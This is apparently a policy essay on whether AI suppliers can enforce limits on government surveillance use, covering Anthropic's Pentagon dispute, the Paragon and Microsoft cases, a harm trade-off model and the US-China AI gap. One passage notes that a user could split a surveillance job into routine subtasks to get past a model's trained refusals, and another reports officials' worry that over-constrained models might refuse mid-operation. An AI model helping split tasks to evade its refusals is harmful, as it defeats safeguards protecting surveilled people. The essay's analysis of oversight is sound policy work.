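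Both readings are partly right. The courts limited how far the government could punish Anthropic, and acted quickly where the punishment was broadest. They did not protect Anthropic's ability to keep both its limits and its Pentagon work, and perhaps they should not have, since even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The serious loss is the D.C. Circuit's interpretation of the 2018 law, which lets a secretary treat an open contractual limit as a security threat. If the full court reverses it, the hopeful reading becomes much stronger.

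The case is less useful for judging whether the same institutions would stop the government from using AI on its own citizens. Anthropic had expert lawyers, a public record and a clear injury. A person whose movements an agency has bought and analysed has none of these, and the watchdogs that might have objected are weaker than they were two years ago. American checks are still strong enough to support the modest version of premise 3, that democracies restrain themselves better than autocracies do. They do not support the stricter version, that a democracy's safeguards reliably prevent such use, least of all when the programme is secret.

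## Whether a supplier's limits can hold

A supplier's own limits might check a secret programme that courts, legislators and voters miss, but the supplier may be unable to enforce them. In her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin called Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. This lack of access became part of the company's defence in court, because a supplier that can't reach a deployed model can't sabotage it.

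### What a supplier can see on a classified network

When an ordinary customer uses Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect a harmful request in real time and sometimes block it. The government's classified networks are separate from the public internet, and only people with security clearances can use them. For the Pentagon, Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further role in deployment. An analyst's prompts go to that copy of Claude, and Anthropic never sees them.

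The copy also stays as it was on delivery. Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than update it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests that each new model must pass.

Suppose an analyst at a government agency gave Claude a year of purchased location data and asked which phones had been at a protest. Anthropic would find out only if someone told it. Even access to the prompts might not be enough, since the agency's files, rather than a table of coordinates and advertising IDs, would show whether the phones belong to Americans, how the agency got the data and whether a judge approved the search.

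A contractual limit still has some value. Government lawyers read contracts, and an official may hesitate to approve a programme that a clause plainly forbids. The Pentagon's effort to remove Anthropic's two clauses suggests that it expected them to constrain somebody, although it may have objected mainly on principle.

### Five ways to enforce a limit

A supplier can write a limit into the contract, train the model to refuse, run the model on its own servers, send staff with security clearances to check compliance, or keep the right to end the contract.

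| Safeguard | Who can see a breach | Who can act on it | What the government objects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The agency itself | The agency's lawyers, or the supplier if it finds out | A company makes policy |
| Trained refusal | The user whose request the model refuses | Nobody has to, because the model declines | The model may refuse during an operation |
| Hosting by the supplier | The supplier, if it may read the traffic | The supplier, by filtering requests or cutting off access | A company could interrupt an operation |
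| Audit by cleared staff | The auditors, from the records they receive | Whoever receives their report | Secrets may reach a private company |
| Right to withdraw | Nobody, without another safeguard | The supplier | The agency loses a tool it relies on |

When nobody from the company is present on a closed network, only the model's training to refuse can stop a request. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution". Its principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom", according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, whom Judge Gregory Katsas quoted in the D.C. Circuit's opinion. A model trained this way might refuse to list a president's critics. But it can judge only what the user shows it, and a careful user could split the job into routine tasks such as extracting addresses and matching names.

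Refusals can also go wrong, as they did at the CDC, and this worries the government most. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The same ruling makes effective limits legally risky. In a passage quoted by CCIA, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor "willing and able to enforce" limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the court in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified networks. This was a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it also meant that Anthropic could do nothing about a breach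 as it happened. The Pentagon does tolerate enforcement it has agreed to. OpenAI, for example, hosts its own model and runs its own filters. Whether the Pentagon treats such controls as a safeguard or a threat may therefore depend on who is secretary.

In the leaked post for which he later apologised, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was writing about a rival at a difficult time, but he had a point. Like the model, a filter lacks much of the relevant information, which may include whose data it is processing and what legal authority the agency has. Hosting the model does let a supplier cut off access and, if its contract allows monitoring, notice unusual patterns such as millions of nearly identical requests.

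A company that hosts its own models can switch them off quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House phoned the company at about 1 p.m. and demanded that it disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within roughly an hour and a half. A formal order that evening barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had no way to switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks. Hosting also gives only limited protection against the state, because the government can order a supplier to switch its models off.

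Audits could catch some abuses that filters miss. An employee with a security clearance can ask where a dataset came from and who approved the search. But auditors depend on the records the agency gives them, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling the public, or even their own managers, about any abuse they find. They would need an inspector general or a congressional committee that will listen.

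Withdrawal is slow on a closed network because the supplier can't take back a model it has already delivered, but it can refuse to provide the next one. Katsas treated the Pentagon's need for new versions as a reason to worry about Anthropic's influence over Claude. That need also gives a supplier leverage if it stops delivering them, at least until a competitor catches up.

### Paragon's exit from Italy

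Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company, sells governments Graphite, spyware that can break into phones. Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence agencies signed contracts with Paragon in 2023 and 2024, according to International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. The Reuters Institute reported in *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* that the contracts did not allow the agencies to target journalists or "human rights activists".

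In early 2025 the messaging service WhatsApp disclosed that it had found 90 targets of Paragon Solutions' spyware, including journalists and members of Mediterranea Saving Humans, a group that rescues migrants at sea. One of the journalists was Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of the Italian news site Fanpage. On 6 February Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2025) reported in *Spyware company Paragon Solutions ends contract with Italy* that the company had ended its contract with Italy. The Italian government denied days later that anyone had withdrawn a contract.

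Paragon and Italy still disagree about who ended the contracts. Paragon says it offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used Graphite illegally against Cancellato, and ended the contracts when they declined. Copasir, parliament's intelligence oversight committee, said in a statement quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore that the agencies had suspended their use of Graphite on 14 February and later decided to end the contract. Italian authorities confirmed rejecting Paragon's offer and cited national security, according to Value the Markets' *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds*.

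Paragon's offer suggests that it was technically possible to check whether Italy had broken the contract. But the company apparently needed Italy's cooperation to do so, and Italy refused. Paragon could therefore end the contract on suspicion, but could not show publicly that there had been a breach.

The committee concluded that the agencies had kept to their contracts. It found that they had spied on Mediterranea's activists lawfully, with a prosecutor's approval, because they suspected the activists of helping irregular immigration, not because of their human rights work. That may have been true, but a person can be both a human rights activist and a suspect in an immigration case, and the government client decided which description applied. An AI supplier that forbids surveillance of "dissidents" would face the same problem if an agency called its targets security threats.

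Ending the contracts cut off the two agencies' access to Graphite, but it did not establish who had hacked Cancellato. A year later, Italian prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked him and two immigration activists at the same time in late 2024, as Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida reported in *Italy* (2026). The timing suggested a single campaign. Giorgia Meloni's government denies any involvement in hacking Cancellato.

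### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft had more control over its product than Paragon did, because its client was using Microsoft's own data centres. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the unit had an unofficial slogan, "a million calls an hour".

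Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with help from technical consultants. In May, Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. That review had therefore missed what the Guardian's sources described.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025). According to Calcalist, the investigators had reviewed contracts, financial statements and internal correspondence but not the unit's data. They found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged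 that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Hosting let Microsoft act, but not see what it was hosting. That is usually good, since few customers would trust a cloud company that read their files. But it means a host may depend on journalists and whistleblowers to learn how its services are used, almost as much as a company that delivers its model to a closed network does.

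The surveillance may well have continued elsewhere. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an article reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The newspaper also reported that the unit seemed to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, well before Microsoft acted. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions.

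Israel was using the technology mainly on non-citizens, so this is not a standard case of a democracy watching its own voters. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" in any country. Microsoft's rule is broader than Anthropic's limit, which protects only Americans.

Both Microsoft and Paragon were also dealing with a foreign government. Israel could switch to another cloud company, and Italy could buy other spyware, but neither could do to its supplier what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. If an American company withdraws from an American agency, the government can also designate it, regulate its exports and frighten its other customers. The two cases show that suppliers sometimes leave over surveillance, but an American AI company would probably face worse consequences for leaving a client at home than Microsoft or Paragon did abroad.

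### Whether refusal matters if rivals accept

The exclusion of Claude tests how easily a government can replace a supplier. Civilian agencies moved first. The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

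Lin's injunction in March let Anthropic sell to civilian agencies again. After the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation in April, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported. By then some officials wanted its newest model, Mythos. Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use it and that NASA, like the National Security Agency, had begun deploying it.

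The Pentagon could keep using Claude, which it had called a risk to national security, during the 180 days it had given itself to remove it. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*, the Justice Department also told Lin that the designation under the 2010 law still let a contractor use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. If officials had feared sabotage, they would have had reason to worry about code written by Claude too. The Justice Department added that the Pentagon could forbid this use separately.

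Rivals filled the gap on the classified networks within about two months. One refusal seldom denies a government much, because the government needs only one company to accept. If eight companies could do a job and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing it, all eight would refuse only about 17 per cent of the time. With two companies, the figure would be 64 per cent. The government doesn't need any company to accept if it can download a suitable model that its developer has released publicly.

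Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered a use for which the government could replace it especially easily. An agency that wants to summarise purchased records on every American doesn't need the best model, because a cheaper one can read and sort text well enough. DHS already runs its tip system on commercially available models, so it could presumably replace one with another. A refusal should matter more where only one or two models are good enough, as may be the case for difficult cyber operations.

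A supplier may still have good reasons to refuse. It may not want to take part in an abuse, even one it can't prevent. It can also alert the public, as Anthropic did when it drew national attention to the Pentagon's demand and the gap in the law on purchased data. Within days, OpenAI responded to public criticism by adding a clause on purchased data to its own contract. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for that change, but fewer people would have known what to criticise if Anthropic had quietly signed.

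Refusal can also make matters worse. If a careless supplier replaces a careful one, the agency gets the same capability with fewer trained refusals and perhaps no cleared staff to ask questions. A supplier deciding whether to withdraw should consider who would replace it and on what terms. Withdrawing does little harm if the replacement would accept similar limits. If it would accept none, the supplier has to weigh its part in the abuse against the restraint it could still exercise by staying, which may be very little if it can't see how the agency uses its model.

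### Whether strong controls give companies too much power

The safeguards most likely to work would also give a company the most power. A contract term gives a supplier little practical control. But a company that hosts the model and can read an intelligence agency's prompts could learn what the country's spies are looking for and cut off their access at a critical moment. A foreign intelligence service would have a strong reason to infiltrate such a company. Amodei himself includes AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power. Even a Lawfare analyst who criticised the designation accepted that Claude raises "some concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government (Lawfare).

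A supplier can enforce a limit without running operations. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, testified that the company had offered contract language disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Amodei wrote in March that the two limits concerned "high-level usage areas". Anthropic's lawyers accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but argued that the Pentagon could have addressed its worries through narrower procurement steps and operational controls. An agency that fears an interruption can also insist on notice before a supplier withdraws and keep a second model ready.

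In 2026, at least, the government also had far more power over its suppliers than they had over it. It got two of Anthropic's models switched off worldwide with one phone call and an order. Anthropic says that refusing to drop its limits cost it billions of dollars in business.

But that could change if one company had a much better model than anyone else and hosted it for the whole government. The objection is therefore strongest against controls that a supplier can use secretly or at its own discretion, and much weaker against limits that both sides define in advance and someone other than the supplier checks. For example, the supplier could be responsible only for making sure its software keeps records, which a court or an inspector with technical staff would examine. The supplier would then have no reason to read the agency's prompts, and the agency could not refuse the check as easily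 as Italy refused Paragon's.

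## What the argument requires of a government client

Even a supplier whose limits hold has to decide whether to serve a government at all. A company can't choose which governments exist, only whether to sell an agency a model, so it should compare how much the sale would reduce the danger from autocracies with how much it would add to the danger at home. The United States represses its residents far less than China does, and people often conclude from this that American companies should help the United States. But the difference between the two countries doesn't show how a particular sale would affect either danger.

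### The trade-off in numbers

Let L be the harm that would follow if autocracies gained the advantage in AI and misused it, and D the harm if a democratic government turned AI on its own population. In his January essay, Amodei treats both as forms of one risk, "misuse for seizing power". Supplying the government lowers the probability of the first harm by some amount q and raises the probability of the second by some amount r. The democratic-lead argument supports the sale only if

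*qL* > *rD*

The left side is the expected harm the sale averts, and the right side is the expected harm it enables. Suppose L is 100 and D is 80, in any unit. D is somewhat smaller because the harm would fall on one country first and might be easier to reverse.

| | q | r | Harm averted (qL) | Harm enabled (rD) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted supply | 2% | 1% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
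| Limited supply | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.9 | 0.16 | 1.74 |
| No supply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones to a tenth of a percentage point, but they illustrate what the two sides have to argue about. On these figures a company should supply the government, because even unrestricted supply does more good than harm. It should still prefer limits, which give up 0.1 of the benefit abroad and remove 0.64 of the harm at home. Dropping the limits would make sense only if they reduced q by about a third or more. To support his objection to limits, Pete Hegseth therefore needs evidence that they seriously hamper the armed forces. Anthropic said its two limits had hardly hampered them at all.

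D could also be larger than 80. If Forethought is right that whoever seized power in a dominant country might end up controlling the rest of the world, D is close to L and grows with the country's lead.

Some people think that watching a whole population violates its rights, and they won't accept it just to make Chinese dominance slightly less likely. They can rule out such surveillance first and use the inequality for everything else. Bias is a more practical problem. A company that profits from a sale has a reason to overestimate q and underestimate r, and so do officials who want the product.

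### When a rival would supply without limits

The table assumes that the government goes without AI if the company refuses. Suppose instead that a rival offers an equally good model with no limits. The net benefit is then 1.2 whether or not the company signs an unrestricted contract, so the company would gain business by dropping its limits, but the country would not benefit. If the company insists on its limits, the net benefit rises to 1.74 if the government agrees and stays at 1.2 if it refuses. The increase depends on the government using the limited model for everything. If it buys both models and uses the rival's for surveillance, r returns to 1 per cent because the limits no longer apply to that work.

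The answer changes if the rival's model is worse. If the rival's q is only 1.5 per cent, for example, its net benefit is 0.7. The company then risks leaving the government with the inferior model by insisting on limits, so it should insist only if it thinks the government is at least 48 per cent likely to agree. This is a good argument for giving way, but only for a company well ahead of its competitors. Anthropic came closest to that position in early 2026, before its rivals joined it on the Pentagon's classified networks.

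Two common defences of unrestricted contracts, that refusing them would help China and that a competitor would take the work anyway, therefore weaken each other. If an equally good competitor would take the work, refusing hardly helps China.

The calculation also shows why one company's limits are a poor substitute for a law. If each supplier expects the others to give up their limits, all of them may do so, and the result would be 1.2 when 1.74 was available. If r were 3 per cent, unrestricted supply would do more harm than good, and a single company could not prevent it by refusing, but a law that applied to every supplier could.

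### How far China trails

The size of q depends partly on how close the race is. Most published estimates of the gap compare closed American models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The comparison is a fair guide to China's position because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, but it leaves out any stronger models that developers in either country keep private.

The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts open-weight models about three months behind closed ones. It measures the time since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. DeepSeek-R1 had been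 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 95 days, so China's best releases seem to be getting closer.

Other measures give smaller or larger gaps. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first became available in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although the developer's own results suggested two months.

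Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but not for questions they have never seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of science questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The larger figures are probably more accurate for new kinds of work, although they come from older models.

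The gap has also narrowed in hacking, which matters more to an armed force than science questions do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But the American lead was still clear in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

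China therefore trails by three to eight months, far less than the three years in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen. A narrow lead could make q larger, since a small push might decide who is ahead when AI becomes decisive. It could also make q smaller, because a lead that a competitor can erase in one release may not decide anything. The first effect is more plausible if AI soon speeds up its own development, since a lead of a few months would then mean much more progress.

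Even a large lead would do little for people inside China, because their government can watch them with cheap models. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens in its hacking tests cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. So the harm that American supply can prevent is mostly conquest and coercion abroad, and L should be smaller than if it included repression that China can already afford.

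### Whether the lead depends on serving agencies

The American lead seems to come more from chips than from government contracts. Amodei calls export controls on chips and chip-making equipment "a major contributor" to it. The United States also loses some of the lead when Chinese developers train their models on answers from American ones, a practice called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents on distillation. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

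A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers gave as much credit to better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can't copy everything a model does, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. But Chinese military researchers have already used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to another Reuters review, published in AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A company that wants to preserve the lead might do more by stopping distillation than by serving another American agency.

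Anthropic's performance since the designation is the best evidence that a developer can stay ahead without the Pentagon. Nine months later, on 3 December, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on Raschka's chart. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Businesses are paying for Claude's development, and the contract Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 per cent of third-quarter revenue.

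This evidence is about who builds the best models. A country could have the best models and still be poorly defended if its armed forces didn't use them, so q would be substantial if every American company refused to supply the Pentagon. q is much smaller for one supplier among eight. It is probably largest in work such as cyber defence, where the American lead is clear and few models are good enough. It is close to zero for sorting tips about immigrants, so the democratic-lead argument can't justify any added risk at home from that work.

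### Six conditions

Nobody can measure r directly, but the conditions below, each drawn from one or more of the argument's premises, should keep both r and D low. Each comes with a test that outsiders can at least partly apply. Amodei would ask something similar of countries that join his coalition.

| Condition | Premises | Observable test | US status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people can vote the government out | 2 and 3 | The opposition can win a national election and take office | Won in November; takes office in January |
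| The law bars inward use that AI makes feasible | 1 and 3 | Government lawyers could not approve buying and analysing every resident's location data | Not met; purchases legally unsettled |
| Independent bodies can see and stop misuse | 3 | Someone the president can't dismiss can inspect secret programmes and has recently changed or stopped one | Courts active, inspectors weakened |
| Suppliers may decline without punishment | 3 and 4 | A supplier that refuses terms loses the contract and nothing else | Not met; courts reversed part of the penalty |
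| Coercion needs many people's cooperation, or an equal safeguard | 2 | Many people must knowingly take part, or someone independent can halt the system | Largely met for force, failing for surveillance |
| The supplier can withdraw | 3 and 4 | The supplier can end the agency's access within a fixed period | Possible for hosted models only |

Elections do the most to keep D low, because harm that voters can end is probably temporary. The midterms showed that the opposition can still win, but they didn't test whether a president would leave office after losing. A supplier should check this condition again after the 2028 presidential election.

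As AI improves, a country can meet the condition about the law one year and fail it the next without changing its statutes. Before delivering a stronger model, a supplier should ask what the model makes easy to do and whether any law covers it.

Independent bodies must be able to see misuse and stop it, and neither American judges nor inspectors general can now reliably do both. The test requires a recent example because a power that nobody uses proves little. That requirement may be unfair to a watchdog whose successes are secret. A reasonable substitute would be a public statement by members of both parties on an intelligence committee that they had examined a programme and changed it.

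A government that punishes suppliers for refusing weakens premises 3 and 4. It removes one of the safeguards in premise 3, because suppliers who fear punishment will stop asking for limits, and it damages the companies that provide the lead in premise 4. The harm can spread well beyond the company that refused. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that in May the design software maker Figma, which took no part in the dispute, told investors that the designation might harm its own sales to the government because it had built products on Claude.

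Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that government actions could lead to lost revenue, disruption and harm to its reputation. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this doesn't show that the losses are likely, and Anthropic's revenue has kept growing. A smaller supplier with fewer commercial customers might not have survived the same treatment.

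One way to test the condition about cooperation is to count the people who must knowingly take part for an order to affect someone. If that number falls from a hundred to five, a new safeguard must be able to block the order, as the other ninety-five people could have. A court that can switch the system off might qualify, provided the president can't overrule it. A log of every search would help someone else to act, but it would not be enough on its own because it can't stop anything.

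A supplier needs to be able to withdraw its model because the inequality can hold on the day of delivery and fail two years later under different officials. Open-weight models fail this condition from the start. AISI points out that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to withdraw it or control who uses it.

Open-weight models also limit what a supplier can achieve by withdrawing. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December by Raschka's measure. So even if every American company cut an agency off, the agency could still use a model about six months behind the best. That lag would matter little for summarising purchased records, so for surveillance the law and the courts matter much more than a supplier's right to leave.

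### What to stop when a condition fails

A supplier can end a particular use, an agency's access or all its work for the government, depending on how far the failure reaches.

A gap in the law or a tool that replaces too many people is usually a problem with one application. The supplier should refuse that application and keep providing the rest. By this standard, any supplier should now refuse to let an American agency use its model to analyse purchased data on residents in bulk, at least until Congress or the courts close the legal gap.

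Ending an agency's access makes sense when the supplier can no longer separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. This could happen if officials conceal a breach, refuse a check they had agreed to, or disable the office that investigates complaints. The Department of Homeland Security is closer to this point than the Pentagon, given the department's cuts to civil rights staff and ICE's handling of Medicaid data. But cutting off one agency achieves little if another can share the model or its results with it, so the supplier's terms would need to forbid sharing.

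A single breach does not necessarily justify ending supply. In the worked case, if an agency ignored the limits and r rose back to 1 per cent, limited supply would still have a net benefit of 1.1. Supply would do net harm only if r rose above about 2.4 per cent. But officials who have broken one written promise about surveillance are more likely to break others, so after a breach the supplier should raise its estimate of r for all its work with them. The revised estimate might be high enough to justify leaving.

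The case for ending the whole relationship is strongest if elections stop working or the president openly defies final court rulings, because D could then become permanent. Neither had happened in the United States by December 2026. If either did, someone could still argue for continuing to supply missile defence, because incoming missiles would fall on people who could not remove their government.

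Failures of the other two conditions call for different responses. If the government punishes a supplier for refusing, the remaining suppliers don't protect anyone by leaving at once, but they can no longer assume they will be free to renegotiate later, so they should get their limits in writing before they depend on the government's business. If a supplier can't withdraw a model after delivery, it should hand over only what it would be content to leave with a worse administration.

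### Where people would draw the line differently

People who agree on all six conditions could still act differently, partly because they weigh the two harms differently. Someone in Taipei may think L matters far more than D, and an undocumented immigrant in Texas may think the reverse. A company has no neutral way to choose between these views, but it can at least avoid counting only the harm its customers care about.

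They may also disagree about whether one agency's conduct is evidence about another. Immigration officers and military intelligence analysts work under different laws and have different habits, which is a reason to judge them separately. But they answer to the same president, and anyone who gives that fact more weight will be quicker to go from ending one agency's access to ending the relationship with the government.

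People also disagree about how a supplier should handle secrecy. A cautious supplier might count a condition as failed whenever it can't confirm that the government meets it. Hardly any intelligence service could pass that test, so the supplier would end up refusing all secret work, as some Google employees wanted. A supplier could instead ask for more proof as the danger rises. It might accept an agency's word about translation software but insist on outside inspection of anything that searches residents' data.

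People such as Alan Rozenshtein and David Gantt, who want public law to set the limits, would object to letting a company apply these tests. They could still use the list as a guide to what Congress should require. Their doubt about companies is reasonable. Amodei cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, as a check on corporate power, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the company's stock market filing, the founders and employees together can overrule it. A supplier that applies the tests should publish them, with its planned responses, before a dispute begins. This would make it harder to relax them for a profitable contract, or to tighten them because the company disliked the president.
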